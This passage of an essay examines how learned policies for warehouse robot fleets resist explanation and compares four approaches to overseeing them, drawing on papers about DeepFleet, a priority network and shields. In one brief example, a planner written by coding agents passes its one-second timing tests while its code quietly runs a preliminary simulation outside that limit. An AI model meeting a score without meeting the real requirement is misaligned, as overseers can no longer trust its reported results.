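A destination with 30 packages in recirculation that takes two new chutes scores −30 − (2 × 2) = −34. The penalty of 2 per new chute makes a destination less likely to take chutes it hardly needs.

A separate optimisation program then finds the combination with the highest total estimate that doesn't use more chutes than are free. Suppose two chutes are free and the network gives these invented estimates of long-run reward:

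| Destination | No new chute | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −40 | −20 | −15 |
| Q | −30 | −22 | −20 |
| R | −10 | −11 | −13 |

Giving P and Q one chute each totals −20 − 22 − 10 = −52. Giving P both chutes totals −15 − 30 − 10 = −55, so the program splits them. Anyone can check this step. The estimates come without reasons, but they have so few inputs that an engineer could chart how they change for each destination. An engineer couldn't do this for a network that takes in a hundred robots' paths.

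The three inputs contain no forecast and no date. The policy responds to packages that have already recirculated, and past demand shapes it through training. Liu and colleagues sorted four years of package arrivals into 21 groups of weeks with similar patterns. At each training step, a second network predicted which of the 21 patterns would lead to the worst result for the current decision, and the simulator used that pattern, which prepares the policy for bad weeks as well as average ones.

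In a simulated building with 187 chutes and 120 destinations, the new policy reduced the share of packages that recirculated by an average of 80% compared with an earlier learned policy trained only on Year 4 arrivals. The reduction averaged about 94% on Year 1 patterns but about 62% on patterns from Year 4, the year the older policy had trained on. Much of the improvement therefore came from fixing a mismatch between training and test demand. On two of the five Year 4 patterns, the new policy sorted about 1% and 6% fewer packages than the older one. The test didn't compare either policy with a written rule, and Liu and colleagues give only relative figures because the underlying data are confidential.

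This policy decides how many chutes a destination gets, without using distance or congestion as inputs. In *Destination-to-Chutes Task Mapping Optimization for Multi-Robot Coordination in Robotic Sorting Systems*, Zhang, Barbosa and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary search to choose which chutes each destination should have. The search takes the best assignment so far, changes a few chutes at random, tests the results in simulation and repeats. It tried 10,000 assignments for each floor. Demand was skewed, with a tenth of the destinations receiving 70% of the packages.

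They compared the results with two written rules. One puts the busiest destinations nearest the loading stations, to shorten trips. The other keeps all of a destination's chutes together, so that the workers below walk less and clear them sooner. A chute closes after 50 packages and stays closed until workers clear it. The table gives packages sorted per time step by 600 robots on two floors of the same size.

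| Chutes on the floor | Busiest nearest | Same destination together | Best map from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 253 | 14.6 | 11.8 | 18.8 |
| 105 | 11.7 | 16.5 | 17.9 |

Neither rule worked better on both floors. On the floor with many closely packed chutes, congestion was the main limit, and grouping a busy destination's chutes drew too many robots to one place. On the floor with fewer chutes, the robots had room, and the time chutes spent closed mattered more.

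On the two densest of the four floors tested, the best maps showed "no clear patterns". Throughput had no clear relationship on any floor to how far the busiest chutes were from the loading stations. Anyone can look up a chute's destination on such a map, but the map follows no rule that a person could state. Automated search can therefore produce decisions that are hard to explain, even when it uses no neural network.

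### Predicting where the robots will go

Amazon Robotics has also trained models to forecast traffic. *DEEPFLEET* (2025) describes four of them, trained on records of each robot's position, heading, goal and load status in Amazon's own warehouses. The models use recent history to predict what the robots will do next, such as driving forward, turning, waiting or picking up a pod.

Training rewards the models for closely matching what the robots did, not for throughput, so they learn how traffic behaves under Amazon's existing software, including the inefficiencies. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* compares this to training a chatbot to predict the next word before adapting it to other uses.

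The models take in demand through the robots' goals, as the priority network does. These records contain real daily, weekly and seasonal cycles, unlike the simulated jobs used for that network and GRAND.

The four models differ mainly in how much of the floor they take as input and in what form. The error columns come from a test on seven days of records from seven floors that Amazon had kept out of training.

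| Model | What it works from | Adjustable numbers | Training data, in robot-hours | Position error | Congestion-delay error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | Each robot and its nearby surroundings | 97 million | About 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | Each robot's history, the other robots and the whole floor | 840 million | About 700,000 | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | The whole floor as an image | 900 million | About 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
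| Graph-floor | The floor as a graph of linked locations | 13 million | About 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

The robot-centric model takes in data on the 30 robots, 100 floor locations and 100 objects nearest to a robot, plus that robot's last five states and actions. It gives a probability for each action the robot could take next. A simple hand-written simulator then moves the robots one after another, and a robot waits if another has already reserved the space it needs. The model then predicts again from the new positions. In the test, this loop predicted movements 60 seconds ahead.

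The image-floor model treats each location as a single pixel, and it predicted that robots would jump large distances from one second to the next. Amazon's researchers suspect that this format is a poor fit for the problem, because robots affect one another at the scale of single pixels. They also caution that the four models are hard to compare directly because they differ in size. The amounts of training data also differ widely.

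Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose to one another:

delay = (actual time − time with no interference) / actual time

If a group of trips takes 50 minutes in total and would have taken 40 without interference, the delay is 10/50, or 20%. A forecast with a 3.4% error is off by 3.4% of that 20%, so it might be 20.7%. With a 186.6% error, it would be about 57%.

The best model thus predicted the amount of congestion very accurately, but the measure doesn't reflect where the congestion occurs. Its predicted paths were an average of 8.7 metres from the real ones, even after adjusting for differences in timing. A forecast that put the right amount of delay in the wrong aisle would score well but be of little use for rerouting. Amazon also reports no comparison with a simpler forecast, such as one that assumes the current level of delay will last another minute.

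The paper tests only prediction and does not measure travel time. It lists congestion forecasting, adaptive routing and proactive rescheduling as intended uses that are still in development. Amazon's public claims go further. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported the company's estimate that DeepFleet would make robot travel 10% more efficient, and by October 2026 Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) was repeating a company claim that DeepFleet had cut travel time by 10%.

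Joey Durham of Amazon Robotics was more cautious, writing in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets* (2025), "We still have a lot to figure out." Amazon has advertised a research job that includes developing interpretability techniques for the DeepFleet models, so it evidently considers the work of explaining them unfinished.

### Tuning a written rule as conditions change

In August 2026, Amazon Robotics researchers published a way to adapt to changing demand without a neural network. Tokekar, Benosman and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Adaptive Parameter Tuning for Efficient Multi-Robot Warehouse Operations*, studied floors where pods stand in dense blocks and robots have to clear a way to the buried ones. The planner gives each possible plan a cost:

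cost = α × slides + β × lifts + γ × digs

A slide moves a pod by one space, a lift raises a pod, and a dig sends a pod that is in the way to another block. Suppose the weights on slides and lifts, α and β, are both 1, and the weight on digs is γ. A plan with 4 slides, 3 lifts and 2 digs then has a total of 7 + 2γ, while a plan that stays within the block, with 12 slides and 5 lifts, has a total of 17. The planner chooses the first plan if γ is below 5 and the second if it is above 5. Raising γ therefore puts fewer robots in the travel lanes but makes each retrieval slower.

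No formula gives the best γ for throughput, and the best value changes with demand and congestion. The software therefore raises and lowers γ slightly in a wave that repeats about every 52 minutes. If throughput tends to be higher when γ is higher, the software raises γ's average value, and if throughput tends to be lower, it reduces the average. It adjusts a limit on how much work can queue at each station in the same way.

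In simulation, this produced 5.0% more throughput on average than fixed settings carried over from a different map or fleet size. When half the stations shut down partway through the run, the gain was 8.4%. A change in γ took about four minutes to affect throughput, much longer than the 60 seconds the DeepFleet test covered.

An engineer can read γ at any moment and recompute the cost of any plan. To see why γ has its current value, the engineer can replay the record of past settings and throughput. The record shows that a higher γ coincided with more finished jobs, but it doesn't identify which lanes or stations accounted for the increase.

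## Why the learned policies resist a plain explanation

The weight γ in Amazon's planner for dense storage is one number with a stated meaning, and an engineer who knows it can work out why the planner ranked one plan above another. The priority network that Zheng and colleagues trained contains tens of thousands of numbers, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them. People call such a system opaque, but they also use that word for systems a company keeps secret and for code most people can't read, and these problems have different remedies.

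### Secrecy, training and mismatch

In a 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in machine learning. An organisation may conceal how its system works, a reader may lack the technical training to use the available information, or a skilled reader with full access may still be unable to turn the computation into reasons. Burrell attributed the third kind to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many quantities and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, sets aside secrecy and lack of training and asks what remains opaque to the people who build and use a system.

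Warehouses have all three problems. Amazon keeps the data behind its chute policy confidential, though a regulator with the power to demand documents could obtain it. A floor operator may be unable to read a planner's source code, but an engineer can read it for them.

Neither remedy would do much to make the priority network easier to understand. Zheng and colleagues published its structure, reward and training settings, and said they would release the code. They designed the network, so they had the technical expertise. Yet they had to run simulations and watch where the robots went to find out what it had learned.

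The network isn't especially large, so size alone doesn't explain why its policy is hard to interpret. The attention operations that process the robots' paths use 16,384 learned multipliers, which would fit on a few dozen printed pages.

### Short descriptions and faithful ones

An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches what the policy computes and does. "Robots in crowded areas go first" is a short explanation, but it has low fidelity if the policy often does something else. Two recent mathematical papers examine whether an explanation can be both short and completely faithful.

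Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model, and measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Rao proved that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must give a different answer for some inputs. If a simpler function matched the model on every input, its program would also compute the model, so the model would be just as simple.

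According to Rao, an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to cover a limited range of cases. A sentence about one aisle during one jam might be accurate even if no single sentence could accurately describe the whole floor. Rao also found that, for a broad class of smooth functions, the length of an accurate explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. This fits the contrast between Amazon's chute policy, which uses three numbers per destination, and the priority network, which uses a hundred paths. But many inputs don't always make a rule complicated, since longest-path-first uses the same hundred paths and can be stated in one sentence.

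Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that four things can't all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an explanation people can understand, and complete fidelity. Leaving out some small terms, their result is

prediction error + length of a faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the environment

The complexity of the environment is the average length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. If, to use invented numbers, this is 1,000 bits and the AI's error term is 200 bits, a completely faithful explanation needs at least about 800 bits. Reducing the error raises this minimum. Suzuki and Wang conclude that rules for governing AI should assume explanations are incomplete, and that explanations should cover the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

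The priority network probably has a short, faithful description, and neither result rules one out. The training code, together with its settings and random seeds, would reproduce the network exactly if the hardware behaved identically each time. That description is complete and may well be shorter than the list of the network's numbers, but it is useless to a supervisor, who would have to run it for up to four days and would end up with the same unlabeled numbers. Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that an explanation must be short to be understandable, but that being short isn't enough.

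The mathematics therefore supports a general warning more than a specific conclusion about warehouse policies. Nobody has published a description of the priority network that is short, faithful and usable by a person, and several aspects of how the system works make such a description hard to find.

### Where the reasons go missing

The trade-off between distance and congestion is stated most plainly in the reward, which counts one stalled robot as heavily as 1,000 cells of travel. But the reward only guides training. The finished network has no separate setting for this ratio and doesn't have to follow it. It may in effect treat a stall in a narrow cross-aisle as far more serious than one on the open deck. The reward is useful to a supervisor for understanding what training encouraged, but they can't use it to recompute a decision the way they could with γ.

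Unlike the priority network, some learned rules have weights on named features that an engineer can list. *Learning to Resolve Conflicts for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Conflict-Based Search* (2020) trained software to choose which conflict between robots a planner should settle next. The learned rule is a weighted sum of such features, so its developers could compare the rules learned for six different maps. In one version of the method, the six rules shared nine of their eleven most heavily weighted features. In another, two of the top three features for the warehouse map concerned how often the planner had already settled a conflict for a robot.

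The priority network also receives no measure of congestion, unlike the network in GRAND, which receives a figure for how crowded each route is. Any information about a jam that the priority network extracts from the robots' paths is encoded in vectors of 32 unlabeled numbers. Crowding may correspond to a combination of several entries, and researchers would need probes or similar tools to look for it. The limited input does rule out some explanations. An urgent order or a long wait can't be why the network put robot 12 first, because the network receives no data on either.

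The network's output is also hard to question. It is a complete ranking of the fleet, and 120 robots can be ranked in about 7 × 10^198 ways. A supervisor would normally ask about two robots, such as why robot 12 planned before robot 30. One ranking orders 7,140 such pairs, and the 160 planning rounds of a simulated run bring the total to more than 1.1 million. Most of these don't matter because the two robots never get near each other, but the ranking doesn't show which ones do.

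The decoder's choice between robots 12 and 30 may also depend on robot 77, which it picked just before, because each pick changes the remaining scores. The reward averages over the whole fleet, so the benefit of delaying robot 12 may go entirely to robots it never encounters.

Even a complete explanation of the ranking wouldn't explain how the robots move, because a robot's priority affects its path only through the planner. A robot ranked 90th in an empty aisle still gets its shortest path. A robot ranked fifth may have to wait if one of the four above it needs the same cell. *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* includes a case that the planner can solve only if robot 1 ranks above robot 2. Swapping two consecutive robots in the ranking can therefore change nothing or determine whether the planner finds a solution.

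On crowded floors, the planner often leaves some robots without a path. The repair step then goes through the robots in random order and inserts waits. With 100 robots, five candidate orders per round and the trained network, the chosen order left at least one robot without a path in 28% of planning rounds on the Amazon-style layout and 84% on the Symbotic-style one. If robot 12 stops, the cause could be its own rank, a path the planner gave to another robot, or the random order of the repair step.

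### Decisions that pay off later

The delay between decisions and rewards also makes the policies harder to explain. Training discounts future rewards only slightly, so the first round of a 160-round run carries only about one eightieth of the total weight, and nearly all the reward credited to the opening decision comes from later rounds.

Zheng and colleagues trained a version of their system to look only one step ahead. It had the same inputs and structure as the full system but ended with lower throughput. They compared the two at only one fleet size, but the result is good evidence that an explanation limited to the next few moves would leave out part of what makes the policy work.

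A written forecast would help. If the system predicted that cell 413 would jam in two minutes unless robot 12 waited, a supervisor could check later whether similar predictions had come true. The priority network makes no such prediction. The second network estimates future reward during training, but it gives only one number for the whole fleet, and the system doesn't need it after training.

### Watching what the policy does

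Zheng and colleagues could not read an answer directly from the numbers inside the network, so they studied its behaviour. In one simulated warehouse, they ran the policy trained for 100 robots on the Symbotic-style layout and compared it with the basic version, which uses random priority orders. They counted the jobs finished between planning rounds. The two systems did about equally well at first, but then congestion built up under the random orders and the number of finished jobs fell quickly. Under the learned orders, that number stayed high.

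They paused both simulations at rounds 0, 30 and 100, and each time drew 100 priority orders from each system. They averaged each robot's position in those orders and mapped the robots as dots on the floor, with lighter dots for higher average priority. Under random orders, all the dots had a similar middling shade, as expected by chance, since a robot's average rank over 100 random draws will usually be within about six places of the middle. Under the learned policy, the shades differed, and at rounds 30 and 100 the lighter dots were in the crowded areas.

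In a third simulation, Zheng and colleagues used random orders in rounds 0 to 29, which let a jam form, and then switched to the learned policy. The number of finished jobs began to climb at about round 45, and by round 100 the floor was much less congested than under random orders alone. They had not trained the policy specifically to clear jams it didn't cause.

To see how it did so, they compared the direction of every robot's next planned move in round 45 with the direction of its shortest path. Some robots at the edge of the jam were moving away from their goals. They had been blocking robots deeper in the crowd that had to get through a narrow aisle. The policy had given the robots at the edge low priority, so the planner made them back off and open the aisle. Once the others were through, the robots at the edge could turn round and continue.

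A supervisor who sees robot 12 drive away from its goal might reasonably report a fault. If they knew about this behaviour, they could check whether robots behind it were trying to get out. This makes the finding valuable, even though it is only a tendency observed in one simulated warehouse with one layout and one fleet size.

The maps do not give a rule for predicting the network's next decision. They show averages, and a robot that always ranks 50th has the same average as one that alternates between first and 99th. And the fleet follows a single order, which the software selects from a handful of draws, rather than the average order.

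It is also unclear what the network responds to. The lighter dots may be there because the network detects crowding, or because it has learned to favour robots in cells where jams tend to form, such as the cross-aisles, whether or not those cells are crowded. The second explanation is quite possible because each cell has its own learned vector. The policy's success on rearranged versions of the layout is some evidence against it, but comparing the same cells when crowded and when empty would be a better test, and Zheng and colleagues do not report one.

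Researchers could test the explanation more strictly by writing it as a rule, such as ranking robots by how many others are within five cells, and applying it to new situations. They could count how many of the 4,950 pairs of robots in a fleet of 100 the rule puts in the same order as the network, and compare throughput when the fleet runs on each. Zheng and colleagues compared their policy with random orders, longest-path-first and other methods, but not with a rule that puts crowded robots first. If such a rule did nearly as well, the warehouse might not need the network.

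Researchers have done little work on interpreting the policies that robot teams learn. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) write that most trained models in the field are hard to interpret and that efforts to interpret them are rare. They favour explaining networks after training, but warn that such methods often produce measures with "limited predictive power".

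### Written planners are hard to follow too

A plan for 100 robots over 20 steps contains 2,000 moves, too many for anyone to follow, whether a person or a learned policy set the priorities. Brandao, Mansouri and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in Multi-Agent Path/Motion Planning*, call such plans "overwhelming for humans to interpret". They interviewed four experts, two of them in warehouse automation, and sent a questionnaire to ten. These experts, who worked mainly with algorithms written by people, wanted to know why robots took particular paths, why they didn't do what people expected, and why congestion kept returning to the same places. Four of the ten asked why the software took so long to find a path. Several suggested explaining a plan as a chain of events, in which one robot's wait affects a second robot, which affects a third.

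Conflict-based search, a well-known hand-written method, shows how a simple rule can produce a confusing plan. The software starts with every robot's shortest path and looks for a conflict. If robots 12 and 30 would both be in cell 413 at step 9, it creates two branches. One bars robot 12 from that cell at that step, the other bars robot 30, and the software finds a new path for the barred robot in each. It then continues from whichever branch has the lowest total travel time. Twenty such choices allow 2^20, or about a million, combinations.

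An engineer can still trace the result. If robot 12 waits at step 8, the record shows that the search barred it from cell 413 at step 9, that robot 30 was due there, and that the other branch offered no better solution. The full chain may be tedious to read, but the record gives a reason for every link. Presenting the chain briefly is a separate problem. Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian (2022), in *Conflict-Based Search for Explainable Multi-Agent Path Finding*, tried to find plans that a supervisor could check in a short series of pictures. This requirement makes planning harder as the map grows.

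Creel's account of transparency distinguishes between knowing the rule a program follows, knowing how the code carries out that rule, and knowing what the program did on a particular occasion. An engineer can know all three for conflict-based search. For the priority network, an engineer can read the code and record every draw and score, but can't state the rule the network uses to rank the robots.

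Hand-written software doesn't always follow a clear rule. Creel gives the example of climate models, which accumulate unprincipled local fixes to keep the program running until nobody can say what rule the whole program follows. A warehouse controller that engineers have patched for ten years could well end up in the same state. By contrast, the version of Zheng and colleagues' system that orders robots randomly is completely transparent. For example, robot 12 goes before robot 30 because a random draw put it first, and the software kept that draw because its plan scored best.

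Brandao and colleagues also built a simple tool that could be adapted to the learned system. When a user asks why a robot didn't take a different path, the tool forces the robot onto that path, plans again and reports whether the total cost is higher. If the planner always finds the lowest-cost plan, a higher cost explains why the robot didn't take that path. An engineer could similarly swap robots 12 and 30 in the learned order, plan again and see what changes over the next 20 steps. But if the original order came out worse over those steps, the engineer still couldn't tell whether it was a mistake or would prevent a jam later.

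## Four views of what the opacity means for oversight

An overseer who can't interpret a network's decisions can put checked software between the network and the robots, replace the network with a rule people can read, use tools to explain the network, or watch how well the fleet performs. The first three approaches have named defenders, many of whom build such systems themselves. Judging a fleet by its results is common in practice, but few people defend it in print.

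### Contain the network

On this view, nobody needs to know why the network suggests an action, as long as it can only suggest and a more trustworthy system decides what the robots do. That system could be an ordinary planner or a shield, which is a checked program that replaces a policy's unsafe actions before robots carry them out. Fences and emergency stops add protection that doesn't depend on the policy.

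The priority network fits this description, because a planner turns its priority orders into paths. Zheng and colleagues favour learned methods that "complement, rather than replace" established planners, more for performance than for oversight. Cathy Wu, the paper's senior author, told MIT News that pure machine learning still struggles with complex optimisation problems, and that expert-designed methods can make the learning task much simpler. Safety benefits as a by-product, because although a bad priority order may cause long waits, the planner and the repair step still prevent collisions within the planning window.

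Researchers who build shields base their case on safety. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states that "any policy under a shield is safe". *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) stresses that engineers specify what is safe independently of the policy's objective. Engineers can then train the network to increase throughput and concentrate their checks on the shield. They could retrain the network every month without redoing the safety work, provided the warehouse floor and the safety rules stayed the same.

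ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, add that a shield should step in only when the robots' combined move is unsafe, and should then change as few robots' actions as possible. They think a penalty for collisions is not enough, because a policy has to try unsafe actions during training to learn that they are bad.

Containment is now a routine design choice in path-finding research. In *Improving Learnt Local MAPF Policies with Heuristic Search* (2024), Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues let a network rank each robot's possible next moves, then use a conventional planning method to pick a collision-free combination. *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) mainly follows the same approach.

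### Replace it with a readable rule

The best-known argument for replacement comes from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin wrote mainly about predictions in criminal justice and medicine, and argued that interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features, simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results helped more than switching algorithms, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions, which the team could then correct.

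Rudin also objects that an explanation can't match a black box in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead of the black box. If an explanation is wrong a tenth of the time and users can't tell when, they can't rely on it.

An explanation can also predict the right output for the wrong reason. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica journalists fitted a simpler model to its scores and found that this model depended on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS itself may not use race, because its scores could depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Similarly, a tool that explains a warehouse policy could indicate that the policy favors crowded robots when it actually favors certain cells.

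People also have information that a model lacks. COMPAS scores do not account for how serious the current crime is, so a judge has to guess how far to adjust them. A floor supervisor who knows about a spill in one aisle would have the same trouble adjusting a learned priority order.

Rudin suggests two possible mandates. Under the stricter one, organisations could not use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Under the weaker one, anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more work to build, but considers the extra work worthwhile to avoid a flawed model when the stakes are high.

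This argument may not extend to warehouses. Rudin limits it mainly to high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) describes high-stakes decisions as ones where even a single error could be too many, and sending robot 12 ahead of robot 30 is rarely one of those. Troubleshooting is a better fit, because congestion or a collision may, according to MIT News, force a company to shut a whole warehouse for hours while people sort out the problem. But Rudin's evidence on accuracy comes from prediction, and it may not apply to controlling a hundred robots that keep getting in one another's way.

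Since Rudin wrote, AI coding agents have made readable programs much easier to produce. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that found a scheduling rule for Google's data centres. Its developers credit human-readable code with "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment".

In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026) argue that neural policies for warehouse robots are hard to inspect, verify and modify piece by piece when operating conditions change. The team includes engineers from the warehouse-automation company KNAPP. Their coding agents write planners, test them in simulation, study what went wrong and revise the code. The language models are used only during development, and the fleet runs an ordinary compiled program.

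Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), researchers at Symbotic and the University of Southern California, hold a similar view. They write in *Late Autumn* that "a change reaches physical robots only after an engineer understands it and trusts it". Jingkai Chen, one of the Symbotic authors, also worked on the priority network, so the two approaches evidently coexist within the company.

One rule that the agents in *Late Autumn* wrote gives priority to a robot trying to leave a one-lane corridor, so robots on their way in have to back out instead of pushing it deeper. The priority network similarly makes robots at the edge of a jam back off. Rudin suggests that if a black box can exploit an important pattern, an interpretable model might capture it too. The corridor rule is a promising example, although the two systems use different planners and the resemblance may be superficial.

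Readable code does not always make a policy readable, however, because an engineer might understand every line and still be unable to work out by hand what a given robot will do next. The agents' final changes totalled between 700 and 2,400 lines, on top of a 9,000-line planner, and some versions chose moves by simulating many possible futures. The agents made these changes in small steps, typically 27 lines each, which engineers can review one at a time. In the most successful run, Tang and colleagues judged 17 of the 24 improving steps to be simple adjustments or rules that an expert could check from first principles. The other seven needed careful review.

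*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) gives an example of a learned policy that a person could apply by hand. Part of it decides when to favour the job with the most work remaining:

1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

AO measures how many operations are available, and ST measures how much their durations vary. With invented values of 0.5 for AO, 0.8 for ST and zero for the rest, the total is 1.00 + 0.60 − 1.47 = 0.13, so the rule applies. If ST rises to 0.9, the total falls to about −0.06 and the rule no longer applies. But the paper leaves studies with human users to future work, so it is still an assumption that people find such policies easier to oversee.

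### Explain it

Poupart and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about models that are interpretable by design. They argue that such models are often too rigid, which can reduce performance, and that they scale poorly to many interacting agents. Distilling a trained network into a simpler model also becomes difficult for large systems. They would rather keep the network and study it directly, which also suits companies that already have a trained network and can't easily redesign it.

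Explanations are attractive mainly because they could help engineers fix the policy. A shield can keep blocking the same bad action without anyone learning what causes it. Poupart and colleagues argue that, with the right tools, engineers could find a misleading cue that a network had learned to rely on and edit the network so it no longer uses the cue, without retraining. They also hope that interpretability will help automate the oversight of systems with many agents. They concede that some explanations are illusions and that the field lacks reliable ways to evaluate them.

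Researchers in explainable planning start with the questions people ask, as Brandao and colleagues did when they consulted experts. *MAPS-X* (Kottinger, Almagor and Lahijanian, 2020) addresses the narrower question of how a supervisor can verify that a plan is free of collisions. It divides the plan into time segments and draws each as a picture in which no two robots' paths cross. If robots 12 and 30 use cell 413 at different times, their visits appear in separate pictures.

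The pictures need only the finished paths, so they could work equally well when a neural network sets the priorities. They can show that the plan is safe, but not why robot 12 had to wait. Kottinger and colleagues also found that the most efficient plan may not have the shortest explanation, so choosing a clearer plan can slow the robots down.

### Judge the fleet by its results

An overseer could instead ignore the policy's workings and track throughput, late orders, stoppages, collisions, injuries and the pace of work at the stations. If these got worse, the overseer would slow the fleet or go back to an earlier policy. Managers can judge human dispatchers in much the same way, without fully knowing how they think.

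This approach applies the same standard to a neural network, a hand-written controller and a supplier's secret software, and people don't need technical training to use it. It can also catch problems that the other approaches miss. For example, a policy might obey every safety rule and still bring pods to one picker at an exhausting pace, and neither the source code nor a picture of the robots' paths would show how tired that picker was.

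Companies and researchers rely heavily on results. Zheng and colleagues judged their system mainly by throughput, and Amazon's public claims for DeepFleet concern travel time. But nobody seems to have argued in print that the overseers of a learned warehouse fleet can ignore how it works as long as the results are good. Safety regulators, unions and worker advocates might be sympathetic to that argument, since they deal with injuries and the pace of work, but none appears to have made it about routing or dispatch policies.

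Tang and colleagues come closest to this view. They expect experts to spend less time tuning planners and more time designing good metrics and realistic simulators, because coding agents optimise exactly what the score measures. Yet they don't think scores are enough. One high-scoring planner was supposed to finish within one second in total and did so in the tests, but code review found that nothing in the code guaranteed it. A preliminary simulation could run for 880 milliseconds before the main search started with a fresh one-second limit.

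### What can be combined

A warehouse could run a learned network behind a checked planner, give engineers a tool for replaying decisions, and track stoppages and injuries. It could also use readable rules for some decisions and a network for others, as GRAND does.

Replacement and explanation can work in sequence, although they seem the hardest views to reconcile. Rudin accepts using black boxes to find out what level of performance is possible. Engineers could train a network, use explanation tools to learn what it had picked up, and try to write that down as a rule. Supporters of the two views would disagree only about what to do next if the rule worked almost as well as the network.

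### The questions that divide them

That disagreement depends on how much worse a readable rule performs. Han Zheng told MIT News that even 2 or 3 percent more throughput can have "a huge impact" in a giant warehouse. An overseer might gladly give up 3% for a rule they can check, while the company might consider the loss far too large. Rudin's stricter mandate wouldn't settle this, because it applies only when performance is equal. A fair comparison would also test the network against the best readable rule that a coding agent could find in a week, which may be much better than an old rule like longest-path-first.

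One objection to containment is that a shield doesn't prevent every failure. Könighofer and colleagues say that a shield's guarantees are only as good as its model of the world, and that it can't protect against a danger the model leaves out. Veerapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that a policy behind their collision shield can still get stuck in deadlock or make very bad choices. A defender of containment could reply that deadlock usually costs money rather than injuring anyone, and that other software can clear it.

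A good shield can also make a poor network harder to notice. *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) warns that advanced collision handling can change how learned methods compare, which may mislead researchers who don't separate the network's contribution from the shield's. An overseer watching a well-shielded fleet could similarly miss a gradual decline in the quality of the network's decisions.

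The dispute over explanations is whether they are both faithful to the policy and useful. An explanation can be imperfectly faithful, but its supporters need to show that people find more faults or make better decisions with it than without it. Otherwise, as Rudin warns, engineers have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

Judging by results works only if faults show up before they do serious harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault causes one major stoppage per 100,000 robot-hours on average. A fleet of 200 robots running 20 hours a day accumulates 4,000 robot-hours daily, so the average wait for a stoppage is 25 days. If stoppages occur at random, there is a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 25 days. A fault that appears only during the December rush could go unnoticed for most of a year. A company may be able to tolerate that if the fault only delays parcels, but judging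 by results would reveal a dangerous fault only after it had injured someone.

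## How much throughput the unreadable policies buy

Zheng and colleagues found that their priority network raised throughput by an average of 25% over random priority orders in the same planner. They tested two layouts, with three fleet sizes on each, and used either one or five candidate orders per planning round. The twelve gains range from 3% to 80%, and half are below 14%. Random ordering is only one alternative, and the network's lead depends heavily on what a company would otherwise use.

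### The priority network against written planners

Zheng and colleagues also tested the network against several written methods, including WPPL, RH-PBS and the simpler longest-path-first rule. WPPL won the 2023 League of Robot Runners, a competition in coordinating simulated robots. It makes a quick plan for the whole fleet, then improves it by replanning small groups of robots. RH-PBS starts with no priority order. When two robots' paths collide, it tries putting one first, and it can go back and try the other. An engineer could trace the decisions of WPPL or RH-PBS, but not by hand in any reasonable time.

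The table shows how many more jobs the fleet finished with the network than with each alternative. Each range covers fleets of 80, 100 and 120 robots.

| Alternative | Network's lead, Amazon-style layout | Network's lead, Symbotic-style layout |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders, one candidate each | 6% to 39% | 12% to 80% |
| Random orders, five candidates each | 3% to 18% | 11% to 38% |
| WPPL | 7% to 8% | 12% to 13% |
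| Longest-path-first | 17% to 45% | 6% to 14% |

Longest-path-first finished 14% to 31% fewer jobs than the network on the Amazon-style layout and 6% to 13% fewer on the Symbotic-style layout.

RH-PBS is hard to summarize in the table because its results vary so much. With 80 robots on the Symbotic-style layout, it finished 20.8 jobs per robot, compared with 18.4 for the network. With 100 robots it finished 14.0, compared with 15.4 for the network, and with 120 it finished only 1.8. Every method had one second to plan each round, and on a crowded floor RH-PBS used the full second without finding a good plan.

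These results are better than learned path-finding used to achieve. In *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2025) quote earlier assessments that learned methods performed worse than a leading search planner and had no clear advantage over simple rules. Their own system beat that planner on crowded one-shot problems by using a network to guide the search. In both this system and the one with the priority network, hand-written software still does much of the planning. Zheng and colleagues left out methods that rely on a network alone because these had not consistently beaten hand-written planners.

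### Fleet size, number of tries and tuning

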